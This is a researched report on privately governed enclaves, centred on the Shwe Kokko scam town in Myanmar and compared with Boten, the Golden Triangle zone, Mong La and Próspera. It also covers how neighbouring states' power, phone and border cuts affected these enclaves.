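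When Naw Betty Han visited on 20 July 2019, construction was under way across a broad area, much of it outside the approved site, and at least several hundred Chinese workers were there. A large hotel outside the boundary already housed Yatai's workers. Her escort, Major Saw Maung Win of the Border Guard Force, admitted that construction had gone beyond the first phase but said it did not matter because the commission might soon approve a second phase of 70 hectares. The commission told her it had received no application, and in 2022 it said it still had not.

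Two months before her visit, the state's minister for security and border affairs, Colonel Myo Min Naung, made a surprise inspection. He reported that building was taking place only in the approved area and that about 100 Chinese workers were there, all legally. The Karen Peace Support Network concludes that he was covering up the truth and thinks it unlikely that he did so without orders from the capital. Work might have paused for his visit, though this is hard to reconcile with locals' estimate of 10,000 Chinese workers in late 2018. Bribery is another possible explanation. Htet Naing Zaw (2020), in *Myanmar Military Probes Bribery Claims Against Officers Tied to Chinese-Backed Gambling Hub*, reported that the army was investigating at least three senior officers for allegedly taking the militia's money to keep quiet.

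### Was it ever a special economic zone?

Shwe Kokko was never a special economic zone under Myanmar's law. In 2020, the Karen Peace Support Network found only three officially recognised zones, at Thilawa, Dawei and Kyaukphyu. Justice For Myanmar also found no legal designation for Shwe Kokko.

A 2014 law requires the national government to form a central body for special economic zones, which then appoints a management body for each one. State governments had no power to create a zone, but Yatai claimed that the Karen State government had approved its zone and authorised its management committee. Yatai's planning proposal dated the state's approval of the zone's interim rules to 18 September 2017. Two months after that date, the chief minister said that she had received only limited information about the project and could not confirm its size.

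The 2014 law lets a developer lease land for 50 years and extend the lease by 25, but Yatai reportedly obtained a 70-year lease that it could extend to 99 years. Yatai's rules also offered investors ten years without income tax, although the law allows eight and Yatai, as a private company, had no authority to grant the exemption.

The "special economic zone" label remained in use anyway. Britain's official reasons for sanctioning Chit Thu in 2023 referred to the "Shwe Kokko Special Economic Zone". Yatai benefited considerably from the name because it suggested to investors and foreign officials that a government backed the rules.

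The Karen Peace Support Network argues that the army-run Ministry of Border Affairs must have approved the project, since the ministry can designate development zones in border areas, but the network offers no document to support this. If such an approval exists, it would be a form of delegated authority, though it would not make Shwe Kokko a special economic zone under the 2014 law. On the known record, the delegated authority there consists of a permit to build and lease villas and perhaps a lease on the land around them, and the rest is de facto control. Myanmar Witness cites a report that the government provided the militia with 68 acres for commercial development.

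### Land

The militia allocates the land. In early 2017 it called the villagers to a meeting in their temple and told them it would confiscate their fields for a "new city expansion". According to the Karen Peace Support Network, it promised 50,000 baht an acre (about $1,640 at the time) and a further 100,000 to 150,000 baht for any house. It did not explain what the project was, saying only that they would have jobs and would no longer need to farm.

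Saw Eh Soe, a villager, told Naw Betty Han that residents had asked for $4,800 an acre but the militia had refused to negotiate. People who lost land did not dare to argue. Yatai's representatives did not meet the villagers before work began. By March 2018 the developers had destroyed several houses to make way for a concrete plant. More than two years into the project, another villager said it had brought local people no work. In an interview catalogued by Burma Library, Min Min Oo defended the militia's businesses, saying that Karen residents share in the profits.

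Villagers in the Golden Triangle could at least petition their national government, but at Shwe Kokko the strongest authority anyone could complain to was the militia that had taken the land. The militia's followers had settled in the area after its earlier inhabitants fled to Thailand, so this was the second time in a generation that people there had lost their land to armed men.

### Gates and police

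The militia and the company both had guards at the site in 2019. Naw Betty Han entered in Major Maung Win's car because the developers did not let outsiders' vehicles into the main construction site. Militiamen at the gate waved the car through. Inside the three-metre zinc fence, Chinese guards at first objected to her taking photographs, even with the major beside her. Local people estimated that about 1,000 of the Chinese workers had security training, and some were former Chinese soldiers.

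*Scam City*, a Frontier Myanmar investigation published in June 2022, reported that people from the original village could not enter the new town without the militia's permission. Officials also had to inform the militia before they came, and Cheng found no Burmese immigration or customs control on that part of the border. The state still kept a register of some residents, and in May 2022 an immigration official in Myawaddy said that 1,225 Chinese nationals were living legally at Shwe Kokko.

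The local police were much weaker than the militia, which far outnumbered all of Myawaddy's police units combined. At a public meeting in the town in September 2019, a resident described reporting crimes by Chinese newcomers to the police, who asked whether the residents could protect the officers. Two years earlier, the chief minister had said that her small police force could control nothing there without the army's help.

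### Rules, fees and disputes

Yatai made most of the rules for business. Its "Provisional Rules" began to circulate in Chinese and English in early 2019, and companies were operating under them the following year. A worker quoted by Justice For Myanmar said that job seekers needed an interview with Yatai first and that no company could recruit without Yatai's approval. In 2020 the yuan replaced Myanmar and Thai money as the town's main currency, although China is hundreds of kilometres away.

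The militia makes its money by leasing land to criminal groups, selling them utilities and guarding their compounds, according to the U.S. Treasury's May 2025 statement *Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations*. The electricity came from Thailand, which later cut it off. A militia major, Saw Tin Win, and his wife owned one of the companies with a contract to import power. The militia also taxes nearby villages. In May 2022 it forced each household in six of them to pay 500 baht, about $14, towards a welcome ceremony and bonuses for returning troops.

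The Myanmar state seems to have received almost nothing through official channels. Justice For Myanmar obtained Myanmar Yatai's financial statements for October 2019 to March 2022, which show small losses and no revenue. The company's only reported bank account in Myanmar held about $39,000 and had no transactions after the first year. Yatai claims its group has about $3 billion in assets and more than 3,500 employees. Laos, by contrast, charged Zhao Wei's company a fee, though a low one, and sold permits to his workers.

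No court settles disputes inside the town. Cheng writes that workers who wanted to leave within six months had to pay their employers compensation and had no legal recourse in Myanmar, Thailand or China. BNI's *The Chinese and Thai Shwe Kokko project and BGF (Border Guards) accused* reports that one recruiter told a Karen news service that Border Guard Force men locked up and beat staff who failed to bring in about ten new people a month. This is a single worker's account, but it is consistent with what others have described.

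A man whom Frontier Myanmar calls Aung Myint arrived in April 2020 for what he thought was a casino job and found that he had to run online scams. His supervisors demanded 30,000 baht, about $850, to release him. His family called their member of the state parliament, who negotiated with the Border Guard Force, and he was free two days after he arrived. The politician had to bargain with the militia because no judge or police officer could order it to act. Ten months later the army deposed the elected lawmakers, and workers could no longer get out this way.

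### From casinos to scams

Casinos were part of the plan from the start, although they were illegal in Myanmar when Yatai arrived. A new gambling law in May 2019 allowed them for foreigners, but the government had licensed none by July 2020. Casinos, some of them online, had already opened at Shwe Kokko by mid-2019. One early tenant built three floors of offices beneath four floors of dormitories, with bunk beds in 117 rooms. This layout is common among online gambling companies in the region, which prefer to monitor their staff closely.

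Pressure from Beijing brought more gambling operators to Shwe Kokko. In 2019 Cambodia and the Philippines began to act against online gambling aimed at people in China, and Yatai advertised in the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville for operators who wanted to move. Then the pandemic ended casino tourism. C4ADS (2025), an American research organisation, argues that this drove criminal groups across Southeast Asia to add scam operations to their casinos. At Shwe Kokko, Aung Myint's supervisors already had fake accounts and prepared scripts in April 2020, so the pandemic probably enlarged a scam business that had already started.

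By 2022 recruiters were advertising openly on Facebook. Frontier Myanmar's reporters found several dozen job advertisements there from a single month, including one for "Customer service (Romance chatting)". A recruiter said the person hired would spend ten hours a day, six days a week, using a false identity to draw people into romantic conversations and then into bogus investments. The reporters found much less evidence of online gambling, and couldn't tell whether scams had replaced it or it continued more discreetly.

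Accounts of the worst abuses sometimes confuse Shwe Kokko with KK Park, another compound in the same border area. KK Park is south of Myawaddy, about 24 kilometres from Shwe Kokko, according to The Irrawaddy. The two compounds have different histories, but survivors from KK Park told American officials that its guards wore the insignia of Chit Thu's militia.

### What the army gets in return

The militia was useful to the army long before the 2021 coup because it kept the KNU out of a stretch of border that the army had spent years trying to take. Justice For Myanmar says the army has also received revenue from the militia's criminal businesses, though the amount is unknown. The Karen Peace Support Network infers that senior commanders very likely had shares in the project. The 2020 bribery investigation makes it plausible that at least some officers were paid.

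The arrangement nearly broke down in 2020. Myanmar's civilian government opened an investigation into the project in June, inspectors began visiting every two weeks, and construction stopped. On 10 December the army moved troops into Myawaddy, and the militia locked down Shwe Kokko, Frontier Myanmar reported. The troops seized almost 150 smuggled vehicles, and the army then told the militia's leaders to resign or give up their businesses. Chit Thu and two of his commanders offered to resign, but thousands of their soldiers vowed to leave with them. On 15 January 2021 the army sent a high-level delegation to talk them out of it.

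Just over two weeks later, on 1 February, the army overthrew the government. A member of the militia told Frontier Myanmar that its leaders had reached a deal with the army in mid-January and knew about the coup in advance. Under the deal, the militia would take the lead in military operations and the army would let it stay in business. One anonymous source is weak evidence for a secret agreement, but later events are consistent with it. USIP (2021) found that pressure on the militia eased suddenly in late January and that Facebook posts announced Shwe Kokko's reopening on the day of the coup.

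Before the coup, the militia had supported the army's operations against the KNU. Afterwards it fought at the front, and the same source said that "we are like a suicide squad". It replaced some of its losses by forcing men to join. On 1 May 2022 about 50 of its soldiers surrounded six villages in Hpa-an township, fired into the air and took more than 100 men. The army's earlier demands about the militia's businesses had little effect. Two commanders moved from managing property to front-line duties, but their replacement was Min Min Oo, who had run the militia's main holding company for more than a decade.

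In March 2024 the militia renamed itself the Karen National Army and said it would no longer rely on the Myanmar army's support. The separation was incomplete. A month later the militia helped the Myanmar army recapture a base near Myawaddy, and the U.S. Treasury found that the two were still cooperating that September. The separation also left the militia short of money, and Naw Betty Han reports in *Business is back* that this deepened its dependence on the scam industry.

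Observers disagree about whether the army or the militia is in charge. The Karen Peace Support Network argued in 2020 that the army had absolute control of the militia, so the project could not have gone ahead without the army's approval. Cheng calls the area Chit Thu's "personal fiefdom", and The Irrawaddy describes the militia as under the army's "partial command". The network is probably right that the army knew about the project and consented to it, because the army had its own officers inside every militia battalion and six camps nearby. But the claim of absolute control is hard to reconcile with the fact that the army tried to remove Chit Thu in January 2021 and had to back down.

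Saw Chit Thu is not independent of the Myanmar military. In November 2025 he reluctantly obeyed an order to send his men with an army division against scam operations in Shwe Kokko, according to The Nation's *BGF's Saw Chit Thu forced to join Myanmar military in crackdown* (2025). He also supported the army's demolitions there in 2026. The army could make him act against some of his tenants, though he kept his militia and its territory.

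### The denials

Yatai denies any part in crime. In August 2020, it said on WeChat that some tenants were "probably" running illegal businesses without its knowledge. After Thailand arrested She in 2022, the company published a statement in two Bangkok newspapers calling its work legal property development. It cited its investment permit and a government plan from December 2020 to upgrade Shwe Kokko to a city. When Britain sanctioned She in 2023, Yatai invited British officials to inspect the site. He Yingxiong, who appears to have taken over the business, told the BBC in 2025 that the company was only a developer and that there were no scams. She, now in Chinese custody, has also denied wrongdoing and says he built the town on China's instructions.

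The permit is a weak defence because it covers only 59 villas. Yatai's claim that it didn't know what its tenants were doing is also doubtful, since workers say that it interviewed recruits and approved employers. No court has tested these statements, and they don't show that Yatai ran every scam itself. But if Yatai decided which companies could hire, and whom, it would have had a good idea of what they did.

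The militia makes a similar argument. The Nation's *Power, faith, controversy* quotes Chit Thu calling himself "only a landowner leasing the space". In CNI News' *BGF says it hasn't bought shares and taken profit from Zha pian* (2025), his spokesman says that the militia owns no shares in the scam businesses and takes no profit from them. That may be true of the scam companies, but the militia owns a fifth of the developer that houses them. Chit Thu also said in Eleven Myanmar's *Kayin's BGF denies involvement in illegal online scam operations in Shwe Kokko* (2025) that only government-approved construction had taken place in Shwe Kokko, but the investment commission's records contradict him.

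### A contract and an army

Laos can cancel Zhao Wei's concession. The 2018 decree seems not to have put Lao police in charge of the casino district, but Zhao has guards rather than battalions, and nobody there could expect to stop Lao soldiers if the country's leaders sent them in.

Myanmar has very little it can revoke at Shwe Kokko. If the investment commission withdrew the villa permit, a little over 1 per cent of the town would lose its legal basis. Taking back the 68 acres as well would raise that to about 3 per cent. The rest depends on the militia, which the army can remove only by fighting it or by finding other troops to hold the border. The army was in no position to do either on the eve of the coup, and the war that followed made Chit Thu's soldiers more valuable to it.

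Yatai relies on a militia that could lose Shwe Kokko in battle, a risk that Zhao does not face. USIP reported that a coalition of resistance forces attacked the militia's holdings there in April 2023. The attack did not dislodge the militia, but Chit Thu's career shows that the land can change hands by force. If the militia lost it, Yatai's investors would be left with a government permit for 59 villas and a partner who held a 20 per cent stake but no longer controlled the land.

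## How do these two compare with other zones that govern themselves?

Three other enclaves help show which features of the Golden Triangle and Shwe Kokko are typical and which are peculiar to them. Boten, in northern Laos, had a contract much like Zhao Wei's but lay right on the Chinese border. Mong La, in Myanmar's Shan State, belongs to an armed group, as Shwe Kokko does, but Mong La's group refused to serve under Myanmar's army. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, got its powers from a constitutional amendment and a statute, and has no armed group behind it.

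### Boten

Nyíri (2009), in *Extraterritoriality*, describes visiting Boten in 2008, a year after it opened. The town's tenant was a private company registered in Hong Kong, but a Lao driver there was sure that the town was in China because, he said, China had rented it.

Two committees ran the zone, as in the Golden Triangle. Huang Mingxuan, who headed the investors' Economic Committee, gave management posts to several relatives from his home village. The Lao prime minister's office appointed the nineteen members of the Administrative Committee, but the company paid them.

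The Boten zone kept nearly all the taxes and fees it levied. The company's annual payment to the state, fixed in advance, was to rise from $700,000 to $2 million in 2011 and $2.4 million in 2014. That last payment would have been $1,500 a hectare, compared with $85 a hectare in the Golden Triangle's first year. The fixed fee also spared Laos from auditing a casino. But Chinese pressure emptied Boten in 2010 and 2011, before most of the larger payments fell due, so Laos may never have received them.

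The Boten zone could also make its own legislation. Managers of the Golden Triangle zone claimed autonomy in everything except defence, foreign relations and legislation, so Boten's claim went further than theirs. Boten issued number plates and identity cards that differed from those in the rest of Laos but were valid across the country.

The company's roughly 700 guards staffed a booth at every entrance. Managers put the number of employees and small traders at 4,800 in the busiest part of 2010, or about seven for every guard. An ordinary town has far fewer police per resident. The hotel followed Chinese check-in rules, so even Lao guests had to show their passports.

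Boten seems to have had no court. By 2008 there had been seven murders of Chinese people, and Lao card dealers told Nyíri that the bodies and the Chinese suspects were quietly sent back to China. Any trial would therefore have taken place there. In early 2010 Chinese media alleged that guards were detaining and torturing gamblers who could not pay their debts, to make their families pay. The company settled other matters with cash, giving 40,000 yuan to the family of a Lao dealer after an unknown driver killed her on her motorcycle.

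Boten's electricity, telephone and internet services came from China, which made the zone easy to supply but left it exposed to decisions in Yunnan. Laos regained more control over policing at Boten than in the Golden Triangle. The police unit it sent in 2010 joined the company's guards in a public safety department under the state-appointed committee.

A company from Yunnan later bought the zone. Boten is now a stop on the railway from China to Vientiane, which opened in December 2021. The zone's developers are aiming for logistics and tourism instead of gambling. Shops accept the Lao kip as well as the yuan, though the zone still uses Beijing time.

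### Mong La

Mong La's government grew out of a communist insurgency that China supported from 1968. The army of the Communist Party of Burma held a large area along the border with Yunnan, where it had its own taxes, police, prisons, schools, hospitals and number plates. China reduced its aid after Mao's death and stopped it in 1989. That year the troops expelled the party's leaders and, with China mediating, agreed to a ceasefire with Myanmar's military government. In exchange, the government let them run four "special regions" as they chose. Mong La is the capital of the fourth, which the National Democratic Alliance Army controls.

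The armed group governs Mong La, and casino operators are its tenants. No company holds a concession over the whole territory. The special regions copied much of the Chinese state, including its prefectures, counties and townships, and adopted flags and coats of arms. They used Chinese in schools and official documents, and some of their police trained at military academies in Yunnan. Mong La is closer to a small unrecognised state than to a leased estate, and it had a working administration before the first casino opened.

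Gambling then paid for roads and public buildings. In 1993 the region agreed with a neighbouring Chinese county to allow day tours, and after the region authorised casinos in 1998, about 3,000 visitors a day crossed the border, many of them officials. One estimate puts total gambling revenue at up to $5 billion by the end of 2004, in an area with fewer than 80,000 people. That is roughly $10,400 per person a year over six years, nearly six times the average income in government-held Myanmar. The estimate is loose, and much of the money presumably went to the operators.

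The region used Chinese currency, and Nyíri notes that the special regions were connected to China's telephone network and power grid. Mong La's rulers therefore needed very little from Myanmar's government and a great deal from China's. They had only low-level official contacts with the Chinese government, and Beijing disapproved even of those.

Mong La differs from Shwe Kokko mainly in how its armed group dealt with the Myanmar army. Around 2009 the army demanded that its ceasefire partners become border guard forces. Chit Thu's Karen militia accepted, but Mong La's leaders refused. They had reason to fear the consequences, because in 2009 the army had occupied Kokang, the first of the special regions, replaced its leader with his deputy and turned his force into a border guard unit. About 37,000 people fled to China. In 2011 officials in Mong La expected to lose their autonomy soon, but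 that September the group signed a new ceasefire with the government and kept its territory.

The label "special economic zone" has appeared in Mong La too. Early in 2019 there were reports that a Shanghai company planned a "blockchain" special economic zone there, but local officials denied that they had permitted it.

### Próspera

Honduras created its self-governing zones, called Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials), through a decree that amended three articles of the constitution and another, from 2013, that set out the zones' rules. According to Diario UNO's *La ciudad privada de América Latina*, a ZEDE had its own legal personality and could write its own regulations in various fields and run certain services. These powers distinguished it from other special economic zones in Latin America.

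Honduras Próspera Inc., a company led by the Venezuelan businessman Erick Brimen, began building on Roatán in 2017. It started with about $120 million, much of it from Silicon Valley investors including Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman, according to la diaria's *Próspera*. According to its website, the zone has more than 500 active companies and more than 1,700 residents from 40 countries, but nobody seems to have checked these numbers independently.

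Próspera offers companies a whole set of rules to replace the national one, whereas the casino towns offered customers an escape from one prohibition. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reports that the zone had its own rules, special courts and a tax regime separate from the national one. Its promoters present the rules as its main attraction. Businesses show that they comply through insurance, so insurers do part of an inspector's job. The zone calls itself the most flexible jurisdiction in the world for health and biotechnology, and says that the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson received a gene therapy there in 2024. Fernando García Rodríguez, the previous government's commissioner against the ZEDEs, told la diaria that researchers there work without any certification. García Rodríguez opposes the project, but his complaint and the zone's advertising both describe loose regulation.

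In 2022 the government of a new president, Xiomara Castro, secured the repeal of the ZEDE law. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared both the law and the constitutional amendment behind it unconstitutional. It found that the model conflicted with the constitution's provisions on national territory, the justice system and economic planning. The judges were unanimous about that but voted eight to seven to void the zones from their creation, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*. On the state's reading, this retroactive effect cancels every appointment made by the committee that oversaw the zones.

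Próspera kept operating, and on 15 September 2026 its technical secretary, Jorge Colindres, allegedly swore in a "civil prosecutor" whose duties covered judicial functions, forced tax collection and public order. Six days later the attorney general's office asked prosecutors to investigate both men for treason and usurping public functions. According to El Heraldo's *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera por traición*, the office holds that no private structure may exercise public authority in Honduras. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

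The company replied the next day that it was not a party to the complaint. It also cited a passage of the 2024 ruling that it says protects investments and property acquired in good faith and within the rules, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). That passage would not necessarily protect the zone's government, because a company can keep its land and buildings and still lose the power to tax the people in them. The company proposed talks to settle which rules now apply and then look for a friendly way out, and promised to attract more than $1 billion in investment if it could reach a deal to operate. The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, answered that he had to enforce the ruling but was willing to hear the company's terms.

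Other parts of the state may be friendlier. *Próspera* (Pineda, 2026), an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, attacks an agreement that the economy minister reportedly signed with Colindres on 17 July 2026, which would recognise the zone as a go-between with international investors. The editorial also objects to plans for data centres and other projects at Satuyé, in the city of La Ceiba, on land of the Garífuna, an Afro-indigenous people, without consulting them first. It cites no document for either claim, so both need confirmation. If the agreement exists, the economy minister was treating Colindres as a partner two months before another office of the state accused him of treason.

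The company has also filed a claim against Honduras at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. It first asked for more than $10.7 billion and later cut this to about $1.63 billion, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). El Mostrador was still using the larger figure in June 2026. Javier Briceño, an arbitration specialist, told El Heraldo that he expects an award in 2028 and that the company is mainly asking to keep operating with the rights the old law gave it.

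Castro's government left ICSID in August 2024, arguing that membership undermined national sovereignty, but pending cases continued. Honduras rejoined on 16 August 2026 under her successor, Nasry Asfura. Swissinfo's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* reports that his government sees arbitration as a way to reassure investors.

### Five enclaves compared

The table gives Boten's position before its casinos closed and the Golden Triangle's before the 2024 raids.

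| Enclave | Source of authority | Police | Courts | Utilities | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Triangle, Laos | State concession and decrees | Company guards in the core, Lao police at the edges | None of its own; the company arranged settlements | Company networks, with electricity from Thailand | The Lao government |
| Shwe Kokko, Myanmar | A militia's control of the land, plus a permit for 59 villas | The militia and company guards | None; people bargained with the militia | Electricity from Thailand, until Thailand cut it off | Myanmar's army or a rival armed group, by force |
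| Boten, Laos | State concession and decrees | Company guards, with a Lao unit from 2010 | None; suspects went back to China | Electricity, phones and internet from China | The Lao government in law, China in practice |
| Mong La, Myanmar | An armed group's control, under a ceasefire | The armed group's own police | Probably the group's own officials | Electricity and phones from China | Myanmar's army by force; China could cripple it |
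| Próspera, Honduras | Constitutional amendment and statute, both now void | Zone officials claim a role, which the state disputes | Special courts, now without a valid law behind them | The law allowed the zone to run some services | The Honduran state, perhaps at the cost of compensation |

All five rulers have held some control over land, because each decides or has decided who builds on which plot. Collecting money is almost as common. Boten's company levied taxes, Chit Thu's militia charges rent and forces villages to contribute, and Próspera had its own tax regime. The Golden Triangle is the only zone where it is unclear how much the company collected. Every ruler except Próspera's has had guards. A developer can do all these things with local staff and without the agreement of anyone outside the zone.

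Courts are much rarer. Próspera is the only one of the five known to have had courts under a national law, and it lost that legal basis within about a decade. The casino enclaves used fines, private detention and cash settlements, or sent the accused away. A judge's order has little effect unless banks, police and other courts honour it elsewhere, and a private ruler cannot make them do so. Foreign states had more success running courts abroad. In 1931 more than 120 Western and Japanese consular courts were operating in China, where treaties gave them sole jurisdiction over their own nationals, according to Nyíri. Gunboats backed those courts, and China abolished the system only in the 1940s.

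Private rule was also strongest in matters that stayed inside the enclave's boundary. The rulers rarely control their own supplies. All four Asian enclaves bought electricity from a neighbouring country, and at least three also relied on foreign telephone networks. The enclaves could not decide who left China or Thailand to visit them. In Laos, they struggled to control even their own side of the border, since the government moved its post at Boten and tightened its checks in the Golden Triangle.

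The form of an enclave's authority affects how it can end, though less directly than the law suggests. Laos replaced its general decree on zones in 2018, and Honduras repealed its law in 2022 and then voided it in court, yet private government continued in both places. If the attorney general's account is right, Próspera's delegated authority has become de facto control. Unlike Chit Thu, the company has no militia, and Honduran police could presumably walk in. The zone survives because the government wants investment, its offices disagree about it, and the arbitration makes any mistake expensive.

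This report covers these five cases because they are notorious for casinos, scam compounds and a claim for billions of dollars. They make up less than a tenth of one per cent of the nearly 5,400 zones that UNCTAD counted in 2019. They are also not independent of each other. When the founders of Boten and the Golden Triangle left Mong La, they took its administrative structure, and even the style of its street signs, to Laos. The three zones are therefore alike partly because one model was copied twice, so their resemblance is weak evidence of what private rulers would do elsewhere.

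Most special economic zones hold no such powers. Nyíri notes that even in China's own zones, the best known in the world, the administration was firmly part of the party and state bureaucracy, although investors and workers had more freedom there than elsewhere. Private government may still be more common than five examples suggest. Nyíri found vague legal jurisdiction in Chinese-run concessions across several continents, with security provided by Chinese guards or by local troops who in effect worked for the site's managers. In 2008, for instance, Chinese investors reportedly signed a ninety-nine-year lease in Uganda for a zone of 518 square kilometres with its own legislative bodies. A lease that never led to a town, or a zone that never came into conflict with its neighbours, would get little press coverage. The known cases therefore probably make conflict with outside governments look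 more common than it is among all enclaves.

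## What happens when a neighbour cuts off an enclave's power, phones or visitors?

China and Thailand have both exploited neighbouring enclaves' dependence on them, with very different results. Boten emptied about a year after China tightened its border checks. Shwe Kokko kept growing after Thailand cut its power in 2023, and building continued after a wider Thai cut in 2025.

### Boten, 2010 to 2011

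After press reports of torture at Boten in early 2010, China's Foreign Ministry warned citizens against gambling in Laos. That spring, Chinese border guards began turning back citizens who did not already have a Lao visa, even though Laos let them get one on arrival. Border passes, which were valid only in a limited area of Laos, also became harder to get. These checks hurt the recruiters who arranged gamblers' trips.

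In December 2010, Yunnan's provincial police then ordered the three Chinese phone companies operating in Boten to cut their service. The zone switched to Lao companies, which charged more. By January, few gamblers were arriving, and five of the twelve companies that ran gambling halls had left. Meanwhile, police in the neighbouring Chinese prefecture demanded that the zone hand over about fifty operators and employees.

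The last and largest hall closed in April 2011, after its owner was arrested in Shanghai on unrelated charges. By May the largest hotel had also closed and the population had fallen to about a tenth of its peak, or roughly 500 people if the peak was the 4,800 workers and traders whom managers counted in 2010. Daily visitors fell from about 10,000 to a few dozen, according to Forbes Asia's *Bungle in The Jungle* (2011).

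Accounts differ on whether the enclave lost power before or after its casinos closed. Forbes Asia reports that China cut electricity and telephone service in March and that the last casinos closed in May. ChinaFile's *A Border Town's Second Gamble* says the power went out after the casinos had closed. Gamblers had mostly stopped coming by January, at least two months before any power cut, so the loss of electricity can't explain the collapse.

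The phone cut did less damage than the visa checks. It was aimed at proxy gambling, in which a player in China phoned instructions to a stand-in at a table in Boten. If the debts grew too large, the player could abandon the stand-in and pay off the stand-in's relatives. In May 2011 people in Boten were still gambling this way over the more expensive Lao networks, but nobody found a way to replace the thousands of visitors a day lost to the visa checks.

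Boten's tenants could also leave quickly. The developer said it didn't run the casinos, which belonged to about a dozen small operators from China, Ukraine, Slovenia, the Philippines and elsewhere. The operators disappeared in May and left the developer with empty buildings. Its chairman, Huang Mingxuan, said the project had cost between $200 million and $300 million. The zone's managers asked the Lao government to negotiate with China over visas and border tourism, but the casinos did not come back.

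China had tried a harsher version of this in 2009 against casinos in Myanmar's Kachin State. Yunnan cut off their water, phones, power and roads, and Chinese troops closed the crossings and raided casinos across the border. Those casinos reopened further from the border. Boten's operators could not move their town because their lease was for a fixed site beside a single crossing.

### Thailand's first power cut, June 2023

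Thailand first cut Shwe Kokko's power at the request of Myanmar, the state whose territory it is in. Shwe Kokko bought its electricity from Thailand's Provincial Electricity Authority through Shwe Myint Thaung Yinn, a company owned by a major in Chit Thu's militia. The company's contract expired on 28 February 2023, and it asked for a temporary renewal. Myanmar's embassy in Bangkok wrote that its government would not renew the agreement, according to Phaicharoen and Boonreak in *Thai authority cuts electricity to 2 regions in southeastern Myanmar*. The Diplomat's *Thailand Cuts Power Supply to Criminal Hub After Request From Military Junta* (2023) reported that high-ranking Chinese officials had been pressing the junta.

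The authority switched off the supply at five past midnight on 6 June. It also cut power to a second area, around the KK Park compound. An anonymous source told Phaicharoen and Boonreak that Chit Thu had informally threatened to close the main border crossing in retaliation, but goods crossed normally that day. Thailand's prime minister, Prayuth Chan-o-cha, called the cut "an internal matter of Myanmar".

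The chief of the Thai district across the river said that Shwe Kokko already had five to ten generators when its power was cut. In the first week, Chinese residents and wealthy businesses bought more, while villagers and small businesses that could not afford one went without, according to Burma News International's *Shwe Kokko city, notorious as gambling hub, rely on generators*.

Thailand cut cross-border internet service soon afterwards. Late that August, Frontier Myanmar reporters viewed the casino compounds around Myawaddy from across the river for *Myanmar's cyber-scam industry limps on amid regional crackdown*. A Thai soldier told them that for weeks the buildings had seemed inactive by day and lit up at night, but since the beginning of August they had stayed dark at night too. The reporters saw what looked like new generators, and residents said these kept the businesses running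 but left less power for lights.

A woman who worked in a scam compound said her boss had moved her to a hotel in Myawaddy town in late July, where she carried on working as before. Residents of Shwe Kokko said new towers built by Mytel, a phone company partly owned by the junta, had supplied the scam centres with internet since July. Workers began installing the towers in March, before the Thai cut.

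Justice For Myanmar's *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (2025) covers a longer period. Satellite images showed more than a hundred new structures in Shwe Kokko between December 2022 and December 2024. Some may predate the cut, which came six months into that period, but Yatai's project also spread to a new site to the southwest. Night-time light over the town had risen steadily since 2019, and the cut made little apparent difference to it. This fits the soldier's account if the dark weeks were a short dip, or if the compounds he could see were worse off than Shwe Kokko.

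The town had several possible sources of power after June 2023:

- **Generators.** They needed diesel, and much of it came from Thailand. Justice For Myanmar saw evidence that a subsidiary of PTT, the Thai state oil company, had supplied fuel to Shwe Myint Thaung Yinn. Thailand had therefore stopped selling the militia's company electricity but not the means to generate it.
- **Myanmar's national grid.** Its supply to Karen State almost tripled between 2019 and 2022, while the country's total supply fell by 10 per cent. Light around the main scam sites grew brighter over those years as residential areas went darker. Supply to the state began to fall in 2023, so the grid probably helped less as time went on.
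- **Other Thai lines.** Thailand went on supplying populated parts of Myawaddy, and some of that power probably reached the compounds.
- **Solar panels.** Burma News International's *Telecom Scamming Operations Restart in Shwe Kokko* mentions them alongside generators, but Justice For Myanmar could not find rooftop panels on any compound in satellite images. They were probably a minor source.

Rents for some flats in Shwe Kokko fell from about 10,000 baht a month to about 5,000, according to Burma News International's *Shwe Kokko New City Project Continues*. The power cut explains only part of the fall, since residents blamed nearby fighting as well as poor electricity, and Chinese businesses had stopped letting their employees move around freely. Builders kept putting up apartment blocks despite the empty flats.

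### The wider cut of February 2025

In January 2025 traffickers lured the Chinese actor Wang Xing to Thailand with a fake job and took him to a scam compound in Myanmar. His case drew so much attention that China sent senior police officials to Bangkok. Thailand's National Security Council decided on 4 February to cut off the border areas, and the electricity authority cut the power at nine the next morning.

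The authority cut 20.37 megawatts in total, which would cost it 600 million baht ($17.8 million) a year in lost sales, according to The Nation's *Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet supply to parts of Myanmar* (2025). Thai News Agency's *Thailand Cuts Power to Myanmar Border* lists five supply points, two feeding Myawaddy, two feeding Tachileik in Shan State and one feeding Payathonzu in Mon State. This time Thailand also suspended fuel and internet supplies. Khaosod English's *Thailand Sets Six-Month Timeline for Myanmar Border Power Cut, Begins Review* (2025) reported that the government set a six-month term.

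Anutin Charnvirakul, then interior minister, conceded that the scam centres might find other sources of power, but said nobody could now blame Thailand for supporting them. The government may have cared as much about avoiding blame as about stopping the scams.

The compounds again had generators ready. A resident of Payathonzu said that large generators had been arriving for two days before the cut, and that scam centres were running on them while local businesses had stopped. DVB, a Burmese broadcaster, reported that compounds in Karen State were also using diesel generators the day after the cut. The Nation's *Myawaddy in chaos after Thailand cuts power to Myanmar scam towns* (2025) describes severe effects on households, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

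Photographs published by Khaosod English show Shwe Kokko much darker at night after the cut, even though Thailand had supposedly cut the town off twenty months earlier. Some Thai power had probably been reaching the town again through Myawaddy's lines, though operators may also have switched off lights to save fuel or avoid attention.

Tachileik also bought electricity from Laos, but on 7 February Laos announced that it was reducing this supply from 30 megawatts to 13. A town supplied by two neighbours can therefore keep some power when one cuts it off, unless both act together.

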